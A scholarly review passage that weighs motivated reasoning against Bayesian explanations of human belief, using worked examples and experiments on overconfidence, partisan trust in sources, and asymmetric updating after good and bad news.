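Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a model in which a person's mind works out the undistorted Bayesian posterior probability of each hypothesis, then chooses which one to accept based on the expected value of accepting it. Both steps are unconscious, and the accepted hypothesis becomes her conscious belief. The title refers to Pascal's argument that it is worth believing in God even if his existence is unlikely, because so much is at stake.

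Suppose an oil executive is considering whether climate change is real. Accepting that it is real is worth 2 to him either way. Denying it is worth 8 if he is right and −2 if he is wrong. If the posterior probability of climate change is 55 percent, denial has an expected value of 0.45 × 8 − 0.55 × 2 = 2.5. This is more than 2, so he sincerely believes it isn't real. His belief will switch abruptly, but only when the probability passes 60 percent.

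This differs from a tilt because the executive's belief depends on the consequences of accepting each hypothesis, not just on which one he would like to be true. A hiker who hears a rustle in the grass may come to believe it is a snake, although she hopes it isn't, because wrongly dismissing a snake would be much worse than a needless detour.

Rigoli defines confidence as the difference in expected value between the accepted hypothesis and the next best one. For the executive at 55 percent, it is 0.5. Confidence in this sense is not a probability, because doubling all the executive's stakes would double it even if his evidence and beliefs stayed the same. Experimenters usually ask people for probabilities, so to compare this model with the others, they would need a further assumption about how people convert this kind of confidence into a percentage.

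## The case that apparent motivated reasoning is ordinary Bayesian updating

The supporter in Little's newspaper example ended up with the same beliefs as a reader who had no wishes but started with a higher opinion of the politician. Sceptics think such coincidences are common. People differ in what they already know and whom they trust, so their beliefs can look like wishful thinking even when they follow Bayes' rule. Hahn and Harris (2014) compare experiments on motivated reasoning with Bayesian standards, and find that experimenters' intuitions about the unbiased answer can differ from the answer Bayes' rule gives.

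### How most people can rationally rate themselves above the median

In Bénabou and Tirole's memory game, most people can overrate themselves because they have forgotten bad news. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, showed that a majority can rate themselves above average even if nobody forgets anything or wants to look good.

Their working paper, *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), gives an example with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skill drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80 percent, 40 percent and zero, respectively. Drivers know these figures but not their own skill, so at first each of them thinks she is average. After driving for one period, they update their beliefs using Bayes' rule.

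| Driving record | Share of drivers | Chance of low skill | Chance of medium skill | Chance of high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 60% | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Accident | 40% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

A driver with a clean record should think she is probably in the top third. Sixty percent of drivers have clean records, so 60 percent will say they are better than average. None of them has made a mistake in reasoning, and the average of all drivers' beliefs is still a probability of one-third for each level of skill.

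The same arithmetic works in reverse for difficult tasks. Suppose the chances of passing a juggling test are zero, 40 percent and 80 percent for the three levels of skill. Sixty percent of people will fail, and each of them should think she is probably in the bottom third. Consistent with this, most people rate themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones. A simple wish to feel superior doesn't explain the low ratings on hard tasks.

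Benoît and Dubra prove that any share of a population below 100 percent can rationally rate themselves above the median. But more detailed answers can reveal a mistake. Suppose people put themselves in the top fifth only if they think they have at least a 50 percent chance of being there. Across a Bayesian population these chances must average 20 percent, so at most 40 percent of people can put themselves in the top fifth. In general, the share of a rational population that places itself in a top group can be at most twice the share that belongs there.

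They apply this limit to a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, who asked students to rank their own driving. In Sweden, 77 percent thought they were safer than the median driver, and 66 percent put themselves in the safest 40 percent. The limit for the safest 40 percent is 80 percent, so the Swedish answers could be rational, but the American answers could not. For example, 46 percent of the Americans put themselves in the top fifth for skill, which is 26 points more than can belong there and 6 points above the limit of 40 percent.

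Even this test assumes that people answer according to the median of their beliefs about themselves. Benoît and Dubra show that if people instead report their average expected skill, a rational population could produce any set of rankings. They argue only that rankings are poor evidence of overconfidence, not that people are free of it. *A proper test of overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) reports two experiments designed to avoid the problem, and a rational model could account for the results of both. Later experiments of this kind found more confidence than a rational population could show if it cared only about money.

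*Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine 2024) shows that overconfidence can last without a motive, even when people learn from experience. In the model, ability and effort are complements, so people who think they are able work harder. How hard they work also affects how much they can learn from their results. If harder work makes results more erratic, a Bayesian who works hard because she overrates herself should put less weight on each disappointing result, and her overconfidence may fade more slowly than another person's underconfidence. In other environments, underconfidence lasts longer.

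### Accuracy-seekers who trust different sources

In politics, sceptics of motivated reasoning put more emphasis on trust. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, ask why American Democrats and Republicans disagree about the causes of climate change. They argue that most of the evidence fits two explanations equally well. A common one is that Republicans reject the science because they dislike its conclusion. The other is that people want the truth but differ in what they find credible.

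Suppose two people both think there is a 50 percent chance that humans are the main cause of global warming. Each reads a scientific report that says they are and an article that calls it a hoax. Ann trusts scientists and gives the report a likelihood ratio of 4. She thinks the article is worthless as evidence, so she gives it a ratio of 1. Bob thinks scientists would probably report this even if it were false, so he gives the report a ratio of only 1.25. He trusts the article's author and gives the article a ratio of 1/4. Ann ends up at 80 percent and Bob at 24 percent, even though both followed Bayes' rule and neither preferred one answer to the other.

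Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem, and they find it in several kinds of study:

- **Choice of media.** People who are certain about global warming later choose less conservative media. They may want to hear that they are right, or they may be choosing the sources they consider most reliable.
- **Resistance to a message.** In an experiment by Toby Bolsen and Druckman, a statement about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The last group may have been defending their views, or they may have already had little confidence in climate scientists.
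- **Backlash.** Another researcher showed Republicans eight messages in favour of government action on climate change, and three of them reduced support for it. This looks irrational, but if a knowledgeable speaker has interests opposed to yours and is addressing someone else, it can make sense to do the opposite of what he recommends.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who believes politically motivated reasoning is real, agrees that many studies fail to show it. Researchers often give people evidence against their views and treat it as a sign of bias when they don't change their minds. But someone who is 95 percent sure of a claim and receives evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should still be 83 percent sure. She may also have already taken the evidence into account, in which case hearing it again should not change her confidence at all.

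A Bayesian who is unsure about a source should trust it less when it contradicts what she already believes. Suppose a source is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing at random, and it denies that humans are warming the planet. Someone who was 90 percent sure of human-caused warming should lower her trust in the source from 50 to 17 percent, while someone who was only 10 percent sure should raise it to 64 percent. Druckman and McGrath distinguish judging a source by its general credibility from judging evidence by whether it agrees with existing beliefs, which they treat as directional. But partisans who rate friendly arguments as stronger may just be drawing on what they believed before. In an experiment by Seana Coulson and others, people rated political arguments according to their existing views, but then updated much as Bayes' rule would suggest and did not polarise.

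The distinction matters for public persuasion because a more trusted messenger may help when people distrust the source, but persuading people who dislike the conclusion requires changing what it means to them. People motivated by accuracy can also end up with false beliefs. In one study that Druckman and McGrath review, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory moved both liberals and conservatives in the wrong direction.

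Druckman and McGrath leave open where people's trust comes from. A difference in trust may itself result from an earlier wish, as in Little's model of related beliefs. They claim only that there is little clear evidence on whether directional reasoning is rare.

### Voters with motives and voters with information

In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021) model an election in which voters have directional motives as well as a desire for accuracy. The directional motives lead voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs (divergence) and make voters' beliefs less responsive to the incumbent's performance (desensitisation). They show formally that this model can be translated into a standard one in which voters are fully Bayesian but have different preferences or information.

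Suppose voters judge a governor's performance on a scale where 0 is average. They all start with an estimate of 0, then see an economic report with a score of s, which deserves the same weight as their prior. A neutral voter's new estimate is s/2, and she votes for the governor if it is above 0.

A partisan wants to believe that the governor's performance is 2, and this wish affects his estimate as much as two extra reports with that score would. He averages 0, s, 2 and 2, which gives 1 + s/4. Because of the wish, he thinks better of the governor and reacts half as strongly to the report. He can be compared with two Bayesians. One has no wishes but has privately seen two earlier reports, both scoring 2. The other has only the public report, but likes the governor's party enough to vote for her unless her estimated performance is below −2.

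| Report (s) | Neutral voter | Partisan with a wish | Bayesian with private reports | Bayesian who likes the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −3, against | −0.5, against | −0.5, against | −3, against |
| −2 | −1, against | 0.5, for | 0.5, for | −1, for |
| 2 | 1, for | 1.5, for | 1.5, for | 1, for |

The last three voters always vote the same way. A survey of beliefs would tell the partisan apart from the Bayesian who likes the party, but not from the voter with private reports.

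For some purposes it doesn't matter whether voters are motivated reasoners or Bayesians. Little and colleagues find that motivated reasoning makes politicians less accountable, mainly because it makes voters less sensitive to performance rather than because partisans disagree. A governor has less reason to perform well if doing so wins her few extra votes, whether voters are unresponsive because of their wishes or because they already have plenty of information.

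The equivalence supports the sceptics less than it may appear to. Because of it, votes and opinions that fit a Bayesian model are evidence neither for nor against motivated reasoning. The equivalence also doesn't show that real voters have the private information that the translation requires. A partisan who says the economy is doing well under his own president, and badly when the other party takes over, would need a great deal of it. The two explanations differ on whether the voter has made a mistake. Researchers can separate them by controlling what people know, which lets them determine what a Bayesian would conclude.

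### Are able people more prone to bias?

Bénabou and Tirole argue that intelligence doesn't protect people against motivated belief, and they treat this as one marker of it. Kahan argues that on political questions, ability can even make the problem worse. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* he wrote that motivated thinking can make people stupid but isn't caused by stupidity.

In his best-known experiment on this, Kahan, with Ellen Peters and others, gave subjects a table of figures and asked what it showed. Some subjects saw a table about a skin cream, and others saw one about crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The obvious reading was wrong. Suppose crime fell in 150 of 200 cities with a ban and in 45 of 50 cities without one. The 150 stands out, but crime fell in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and 90 percent of the others.

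Numerate subjects did better on the skin cream problem, but on the gun problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The gap between left and right there was widest among the most numerate. Kahan's explanation is that everyone is tempted to accept a first impression they like, but only numerate people can find the flaw in one they dislike.

A sceptic can accept most of this without assuming that people's wishes affect their reasoning. Someone who already has good reason to think that handgun bans fail will be surprised by a table that seems to show them working, and it is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Checking helps only those who can do the arithmetic, so the gap will again be widest among the numerate. Party loyalty and prior beliefs about guns are correlated, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

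Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raise this objection in *Bayesian or biased?*, along with two others. Experiments of this kind usually have no unbiased benchmark, and they measure how people judge new information instead of what they believe afterwards. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) argues that standard study designs often can't support causal conclusions.

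In two studies of their own, Tappin and colleagues asked Americans how likely various partisan claims were to be true, gave them signals that were informative but sometimes wrong, and asked again. This let the researchers calculate a benchmark for each person, which was what that person should have concluded from the signals and his or her own prior. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Analytic thinkers consistently ended up closer to the benchmark than other people did, and the researchers found little evidence that they deviated further from it in the direction of their politics.

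This is a serious problem for the general claim that ability magnifies bias. It is less decisive against Kahan's explanation, because a bare signal that a claim is true or false gives a clever person little to find fault with. If ability helps people construct justifications, as Kunda's account suggests, it should increase bias the most when the evidence is complicated.

### A message that tells a Bayesian nothing

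Michael Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which differences in prior beliefs should not matter. It works as follows:

1. A subject answers a factual question with a number, such as one about crime under President Obama. She has to choose a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is the median of her beliefs.
2. The computer picks one of two sources at random. True News always tells the truth and Fake News always lies.
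3. The source tells her that the right answer is above her number, or that it is below it. She does not know which source she has heard from.
4. She states the probability that the message came from True News.

She puts the chance that the answer is above her number at 50 percent. The next table shows the message each source would then give.

| Source | If the answer is above her guess (50%) | If the answer is below her guess (50%) | Overall chance of saying "above" |
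|---|---|---|---|
| True News | "Above" | "Below" | 50% |
| Fake News | "Below" | "Above" | 50% |

Both sources are equally likely to say "above" and equally likely to say "below", so the likelihood ratio is 1 for either message and a Bayesian learns nothing about which source she has heard from. This is true whatever she believed before, because the message always refers to her own median. If the source had instead said that crime was high, someone who already thought so would have had good reason to trust it more.

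The design also rules out several errors that Benjamin describes. Someone who underweights evidence still learns nothing from a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who neglects the prior probability of hearing from True News neglects it equally for both messages.

Thaler questioned about 1,000 Americans online on nine political topics, including racial discrimination, gun laws and refugees, as well as on some neutral topics and their own performance. On the political topics, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be from True News if it favoured their party's position than if it went against it (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was clear for eight of the nine topics taken separately, and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. Subjects also tended to trust messages that flattered their own performance. Thaler repeated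 the experiment a year later with new subjects and a preregistered plan, and the main results held up.

The effect is moderate. If trust was centred on 50 percent, a gap of 9 points means subjects multiplied the odds of True News by about 1.2 after a welcome message and divided them by about 1.2 after an unwelcome one. But subjects also changed their answers to the original questions after these uninformative messages. They were more likely to move away from the average answer than towards it, so polarisation doesn't require real information.

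A sceptic's best remaining reply is that people may not have stated their true medians, since the test is sensitive to small errors in them. Suppose the two sources are equally likely and a Republican privately thinks there is a 54.5 percent chance that crime was higher than the number she gave. She should then put the chance of True News at 54.5 percent after hearing "above" and 45.5 percent after hearing "below", which would produce the whole 9-point gap without any bias. To explain Thaler's results, though, people would have to skew their answers away from their own party's position on topic after topic. Thaler checked whether the results came from subjects with skewed beliefs who misstated their medians, and found that they didn't. He also points out that subjects who mistakenly thought Fake News sent random messages should still have learned nothing about which source they were hearing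 from.

The experiment can't detect a pure tilt in someone's existing beliefs, because her stated median already includes it. The 9-point gap therefore shows that people distort new information, on top of any bias they already had. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) applies the same design to good news more generally and finds that it doesn't always lead to motivated reasoning.

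### Flattering messages and where they come from

Qiao reviews two further experiments on how people judge the source of news about themselves. In Bolte and Fan (2024), subjects took an intelligence test and then received two identical reports on their performance, which could be two independent pieces of evidence or the same piece twice. Subjects thought the reports were about 4 percentage points more likely to be independent when they were favourable than when they were unfavourable.

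This did not lead to a significant bias in what subjects believed about their own scores, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a report is right 75 percent of the time and a person initially thinks she is equally likely to have done well or badly. Two favourable reports should raise her confidence that she did well to 90 percent if they are independent and 75 percent if one is a copy. The difference is 15 points, so a shift of 4 points in the probability she assigns to independence changes her confidence by only 0.6 points. An experimenter who measured only her belief about her score would probably miss the distortion.

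In Avtar and Ballyk's (2026) experiment, subjects received a message about themselves from one of two sources, one more informative than the other, and estimated the probability that it came from the better one. Their estimates were biased in the direction that flattered them, and more so when knowing the source should have made a bigger difference to their conclusions. One would expect this if people distort their trust in a source to support another belief. A person who wants to believe a compliment has a lot to gain from attributing it to the better source if the two are right 90 and 60 percent of the time, but almost nothing to gain if they are right 76 and 74 percent of the time.

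### Changing the order of the evidence

These experiments have a clear right answer because their artificial messages come from a source with a known chance of lying. Real political news doesn't come from such a source. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to use more natural information, based on the order in which people receive it. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian's final belief. But if one piece of evidence makes someone want a particular conclusion to be true, it may distort how they read later pieces, but not those they have already read.

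In their first experiment, they had Americans read arguments for and against real ballot propositions. Participants learned which party's members tended to support a proposition either before or after they read the arguments. They showed all the usual signs of bias. Arguments persuaded them more if they fitted their own views or their party's position, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came before the arguments than when it came after. Participants apparently treated their party's support as evidence that a proposition was good, as Druckman and McGrath would expect. Like Thaler's test, however, this one would not detect a pure tilt.

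In the second experiment, which had no endorsements, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned subjects to argue for or against a proposition. They told subjects which side they were on either before or after they read the information. Among those told afterwards, subjects arguing in favour were about 7 percent more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposition. Among those told beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 percent. About half of the extra effect seems to have built up during the reading, as the beliefs of those preparing to argue in favour drifted upwards. There was no clear sign that they remembered the helpful facts better.

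Order can also affect beliefs because people tend to remember best what they read first and last. That is less likely to explain these results, because the endorsement in the first experiment also came first or last and its position made no difference. Little and Nunnari suggest, more speculatively, that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend more time arguing.

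## Do people discount bad news more than good news?

In Bénabou and Tirole's account, people retain bad news less often than good news. The account therefore predicts that people will respond more or less properly to good news and too weakly to bad. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Gottlieb in which this failure to learn persists even if new feedback arrives every period forever.

Thaler's subjects received messages that should not have changed their beliefs about the source. To test for asymmetric updating, experimenters instead give people informative messages and compare how much they revise their beliefs after good news and after bad news.

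### The standard experiment

Möbius and colleagues set the pattern with an experiment on intelligence, which they describe in *Managing Self-Confidence*, a paper that circulated from 2010 and appeared in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Subjects take an intelligence test, and the experimenters rank their scores.
2. Each subject states the probability that she scored in the top half.
3. She receives a message that she did, or that she didn't. She knows that it has a 75 percent chance of being right.
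4. She states the probability again. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat with new messages.

The experimenters know each subject's prior and the reliability of the messages, so they can calculate what a Bayesian would conclude. This answers Benoît and Dubra's point that people may have good private reasons to rate themselves highly. Such reasons affect the prior, but not how far a message of known reliability should move it.

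Subjects also need a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a subject thinks she has a 60 percent chance of being in the top half. She states a number, and the computer then draws another at random between 0 and 100. If the computer's number is at least as high as hers, she enters a lottery with that percentage chance of a prize. If it is lower, she wins the same prize only if she is in the top half. Stating 80 would hurt her if the computer drew 70, because she would have what she thinks is a 60 percent chance of the prize instead of 70. Stating 40 would hurt her if the computer drew 50, because she would have a 50 percent chance instead of 60. Her best answer is therefore 60, whatever her attitude to risk.

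### Measuring the response to each kind of news

To analyse the answers, economists usually take logarithms of the formula that Benjamin uses, and allow good and bad news to have different weights:

log posterior odds = d × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

where c equals cG after good news and cB after bad news. A regression then estimates the three coefficients from subjects' answers.

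| Coefficient | Below 1 | Equal to 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (weight on the prior) | Base-rate neglect | Bayesian | Confirmation bias |
| cG (weight on good news) | Too little response | Bayesian | Too much response |
| cB (weight on bad news) | Too little response | Bayesian | Too much response |

Asymmetric updating means cG is greater than cB. If both are below 1, the person is also conservative: she responds too little to news of either kind. For example, a subject who starts at 50 percent and receives a message that is right 75 percent of the time should move to 75 percent after good news or 25 percent after bad news. If her cG is 0.5 and her cB is 0.25, she will move only to 63 or 43 percent.

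Assuming that d is 1 can create a false asymmetry. Suppose a confident subject starts at 80 percent and gives both kinds of news full weight, but her d is 0.8. She will move to 90 percent after good news and 50 percent after bad news, while a Bayesian would move to 92 and 57 percent. An economist who assumed that d was 1 would estimate her weights at 0.75 for good news and 1.25 for bad news, and would wrongly conclude that she was pessimistic.

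A less obvious problem is that in experiments on ability, good news goes mostly to able people. Suppose high scorers update correctly (c = 1), low scorers respond too weakly to all news (c = 0.6), and nobody treats good and bad news differently. If high scorers receive three-quarters of the good messages and a quarter of the bad ones, the average weight is 0.9 on good news and 0.7 on bad news. To rule out this explanation for the gap, researchers need to compare people of similar ability who received different messages by chance, or study beliefs about something unrelated to ability.

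### The first results

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied beliefs about intelligence and attractiveness. Subjects gave a probability for each rank they might hold, then learned whether they ranked above or below another subject chosen at random. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to hold any rank in a group of ten, so her expected rank is 5.5. Her expected rank should improve to 3.7 if she learns that she ranks above the other subject, and worsen to 7.3 if she learns that she ranks below.

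In Eil and Rao's experiment, subjects updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes after good news. After bad news, they took little account of the strength of the evidence, and their responses were much less predictable. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference. At the end, subjects who had come to think well of themselves were willing to pay to learn their true rank, while those who had come to think badly of themselves were willing to pay to avoid learning it.

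Bénabou and Tirole cite Eil and Rao's study as showing an asymmetry in beliefs about both intelligence and attractiveness. But Kai Barron, an economist who later ran a similar experiment, notes that the study found it only for attractiveness. That finding is more convincing because differences in reasoning ability could not easily explain an asymmetry in beliefs about looks. However, a general wish to think well of oneself should have affected both beliefs.

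Möbius and colleagues found that subjects gave substantially more weight to positive than to negative feedback about their intelligence, and responded too little to both. When some of the same subjects repeated the task on behalf of a robot, whose score was unrelated to their own, both biases were much weaker.

In their theory, giving good news more weight than bad and underreacting to both work well together for someone who wants to stay confident. For example, suppose a woman in the bottom half wants to keep her confidence at a moderate level. Three-quarters of her messages will be bad, so she must give each good message three times the weight of a bad one to keep her confidence from sinking. But if she gave good messages their full weight, a lucky run would make her far too confident, so she keeps her confidence steady by responding weakly to all messages.

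Möbius and colleagues also found that when subjects' beliefs changed for reasons outside their control, their willingness to enter a competition changed too. The effect was similar for more and less biased subjects. This suggests that subjects meant what they reported and that they did not correct for their bias when they acted, whereas a person with full metacognition would have.

For evidence from outside the laboratory, Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Wiswall and Zafar (2015) of college students' beliefs about earnings. The students estimated their own future earnings and the average earnings in various subjects, then learned the true averages. They raised their own expected earnings by $347 for every $1,000 by which they had underestimated the average, but lowered them by only $159 for every $1,000 by which they had overestimated it.

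The first revision is more than twice the second, but the second estimate is imprecise, and Bénabou notes that the study could not reject that the two were equal. The study also had no Bayesian benchmark. A student who bases her estimate of her own earnings on what her relatives earn has little reason to change it when she learns the national average. Such students may have been more common among those who overestimated the average.

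### Experiments with the opposite result, or none

In an experiment by Ertac (2011), subjects gave more weight to bad news about their performance than to good news. The setting was slightly different, in that performance had three possible levels and a message could establish whether a subject was at one of them.

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, also found that subjects gave more weight to negative messages, but drew a different conclusion because he had more comparisons. He asked 326 people at New York University about four events:

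- whether they had scored in the top 15 percent on a quiz of maths and verbal skills (or, for a random 30 percent of subjects, whether someone else in the room had)
- whether they had correctly estimated the temperature in New York on a past date
- whether two different rolls of virtual dice had produced particular results.

For each event, subjects drew a token that gave them an even chance of having $80 at stake on it. They then received three messages, each with a two-thirds chance of being right. A message that an event had happened was good news if they stood to win $80 from it or if the event concerned their own quiz score. If the event was a dice roll in which they had no stake, the message was neutral.

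The table gives Coutts's estimated weights, along with what they imply for someone who starts at 36 percent, the average prior.

| | Weight on "it happened" | Weight on "it didn't happen" | Belief after "it happened" | Belief after "it didn't happen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 53% | 22% |
| Subjects with something at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 | 47% | 26% |
| Subjects with nothing at stake | 0.58 | 0.81 | 47% | 25% |

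Coutts's subjects updated their beliefs too little and gave too little weight to positive messages in particular, but they did this just as much when they had no reason to care about the answer. Coutts warns that a single comparison can mislead. Subjects' updating was about as asymmetric for dice as for their own quiz scores, but less asymmetric for someone else's score. Comparing only the two quiz scores could therefore have suggested a bias about the self. The same warning applies to the study by Möbius and colleagues, whose only neutral case was a robot.

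However, most of Coutts's evidence concerns money. Only about 30 percent of the cases in which subjects had something at stake involved their own quiz performance. His published estimates also do not rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, having a stake could have raised the weight on good news relative to bad by as much as 0.2.

### When only money is at stake

Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, removed self-image from the experiment. For his 222 participants in London and Berlin, a computer picked one of two urns. One held five blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and five red. He told participants the prior probability that the computer had picked the mostly blue urn, which ranged from one in six to five in six. They then saw five draws and reported their belief after each. Some participants received £10 if it was the mostly blue urn and only 10 pence if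 it was the mostly red one, so a blue ball was good news. Others received 10 pence either way.

Barron assigned the priors and the draws at random, so good news did not go to a particular type of person. But participants could earn money for accurate answers as well as from their stake in the outcome, so someone who dislikes risk may understate the chance of the blue urn to earn more for accuracy if she loses the £10. This hedging could hide wishful thinking.

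Barron dealt with this problem in two ways. He asked participants about events with known probabilities, such as whether a random number would fall between 1 and 75, under the same payments. If someone reported 65 percent when the true probability was 75 percent, he could use the gap to correct her other answers. He also split the participants with a £10 stake into two equal groups. The first saw a table of their total payments, which made the chance to hedge obvious, and the second saw a table of the accuracy payments alone. The first group reported lower probabilities, but after the correction the two groups' beliefs were similar.

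| Group | Weight on the prior | Weight on blue balls | Weight on red balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pay for either urn | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| £10 for the blue urn, hedging obvious | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| £10 for the blue urn, hedging less obvious | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

None of these weights differs significantly from 1, and the weights on blue and red balls don't differ significantly from each other in any group. Barron also ran a simpler test, comparing people who had the same prior and had seen one equally informative ball, but for whom the ball was good, bad or neutral news. None of the 45 comparisons showed a significant difference. Most individuals responded about equally strongly to the two colours, so the averages were not the result of large groups of optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out.

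Barron's main figures leave out participants who often moved their beliefs in the wrong direction, but including them did not change the result. The published figures do not rule out a small bias in favour of good news, of up to about 0.2. The stakes were also small, though stakes of $80 in Coutts's study made no difference either.

### Good news about the world

Thaler's *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* examines whether people distort news simply because it is pleasant. Almost everyone would be glad to learn that fewer children are dying of cancer, and sorry to learn that Americans are becoming less satisfied with their lives, but few people have any practical use for believing either.

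A belief can also be useful without being pleasant. A high murder rate under President Obama is bad news for everyone, but it also supports the political identity of a Republican who thinks Obama's policies failed. Thaler's earlier experiment showed that people trust such politically convenient messages more than inconvenient ones. His later paper found that pleasant news about the world does not get this extra trust just because it is pleasant.

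This fits Bénabou and Tirole's view that motivated beliefs serve a purpose, but it is harder to reconcile with a theory in which people believe whatever makes them happier. A defender of anticipatory utility could reply that most people rarely think about cancer statistics, so distorting them brings little comfort.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

Barron counted three economics papers in which people drew stronger conclusions from good news, three in which they drew stronger conclusions from bad news, and five, including his own, that found no asymmetry. The count ignores differences in the studies' size and quality, but it rules out any simple claim that experiments generally find a good-news bias.

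Someone who is already confident and has a confirmation bias will seem to favour good news. But of the three papers that found a good-news effect, only one found signs of such a bias, and Eil and Rao and Möbius and colleagues did not. The mix of messages may matter more. Coutts's events were rare, so 63 percent of his messages were negative, and subjects who had received more negative messages gave negative messages more weight. Möbius and colleagues asked about the top half instead of the top 15 percent, so their messages would have been more evenly balanced.

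People may process news about themselves differently from news about money or the weather. Barron suggests that this difference could have evolved because self-confidence may bring social advantages, while misjudging the outside world mostly leads to mistakes. Consistent with this idea, experiments where only money is at stake have generally found no good-news bias. But the idea does not explain why experiments on beliefs about the self have produced conflicting results.

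Qiao reports that Drobner (2022) found that participants updated optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth immediately, and without bias when they did. The emotional model predicts this because a comforting belief is worth less when people will soon learn the truth.

Drobner's result could also help explain why studies differ. Eil and Rao's subjects could pay to avoid learning their rank, while Barron's participants knew they would learn the outcome when they were paid at the end of a session of about 90 minutes. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and people who are about to learn the truth may simply report their beliefs more carefully to avoid looking foolish.

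If people distort evidence by finding excuses to dismiss it, as Kunda thought, they should do so more when they don't know how reliable it is. Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) tested this with three kinds of feedback. Some participants knew how accurate their feedback was. Others knew only the probability of each possible level of accuracy. The rest received ambiguous feedback, with no such probabilities.

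Asymmetric updating was strongest when participants knew how accurate the feedback was and absent when the feedback was ambiguous, the opposite of what Kunda's account suggests. One possible explanation is that ambiguity made participants cautious, and their caution cancelled out wishful thinking. Suppose feedback could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent accurate. A cautious person might assume 60 percent when the news is good and 90 percent when it is bad. If she first gave the good outcome a 50 percent chance, she would raise that to only 60 percent after good news but lower it to 10 percent after bad news.

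Hu and Papadokonstantaki's finding does not settle the question. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found that wishful thinking about possible losses was stronger when the evidence was more ambiguous. Barron reviewed the older experiments and found mixed results even among those in which people had to form their own uncertain priors.

People may protect their self-image by changing what they believe about something else. In an experiment by Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024), participants received feedback that depended on both their own and a teammate's performance. They distorted their beliefs about both in a way that let them think better of their own ability. An experiment that gives feedback about one person alone could miss this bias, which is common at work, because participants have no teammate to blame.

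### The dispute over optimistic updating in psychology

Psychologists have mostly reported a clear good-news bias. In a study by Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011), subjects estimated their own chances of misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. They then learned how common each misfortune was and gave a new estimate. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse.

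According to Bénabou and Tirole, the subjects remembered the figures well even though they had updated asymmetrically. Different parts of the prefrontal cortex responded to good and bad surprises, and the response to bad surprises was weaker in very optimistic people. The subjects seem to have given the bad news too little weight without forgetting it. Bénabou and Tirole say their model covers this case too, because misreading bad news and forgetting it have the same effect on later beliefs.

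Punit Shah and colleagues (2016), among them the sceptics Hahn and Harris, argued that many studies of this kind have flawed methods. For example, suppose a woman who has never smoked believes, correctly, that the average risk of a lung disease is 6 percent and her own is 1 percent. A researcher tells her that the average is 6 percent, and she keeps her estimate at 1. If the researcher compares the average only with her estimate of her own risk, he will count this as bad news that she ignored, although she has learned nothing new. A man who thought that both the average risk and his own were 10 percent should lower his estimate to 6 when told the same figure, and the researcher will count this as good news that the man accepted.

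Most people believe they are less likely than others to suffer a serious illness or accident, so cases like the woman's could be common. Researchers can avoid the problem by also asking subjects what they think the average is, as Wiswall and Zafar did.

Another difficulty is that if a study asks only about misfortunes, responding to good news always means lowering an estimate. People who found it easier to lower an estimate than to raise it would then look like optimists. Marks and Baines (2017) still found optimistic updating when they included pleasant events, and Garrett and Sharot (2017) argued that the bias survives Shah and colleagues' criticisms.

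The psychologists' questions are closer to the beliefs that matter in real life. People may not learn the answers for decades, and the emotional model predicts the most denial when the wait is that long. But as Coutts points out, researchers usually can't pay people for accurate beliefs about events so far in the future. They also rarely know how informative an average should be for a particular person. The economists' experiments have better benchmarks but study less important beliefs.

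### What a null result would count against

Some models of motivated belief predict no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news. In the optimal expectations model, people choose their beliefs at the start and then update by Bayes' rule. A pure tilt raises beliefs equally before and after the news. Null results are therefore not evidence against either model, but a reliable good-news effect would be evidence against at least their simplest forms.

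The memory game predicts asymmetry only under some conditions. The inventor who corrected fully for her selective memory responded equally weakly to good and bad news, so an experimenter would have classed her as conservative and even-handed. People who deceive themselves can therefore be conservative without being asymmetric. But this pattern is only weak evidence of self-deception, because Coutts's subjects were just as conservative about dice.

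Barron's result is harder to reconcile with denial, because his participants responded fully to both good and bad news. His experiment counts against the idea that people automatically distort any news that affects their interests. It is weaker evidence against Bénabou's emotional model, which predicts realism when the stakes are small and the truth will soon be known.

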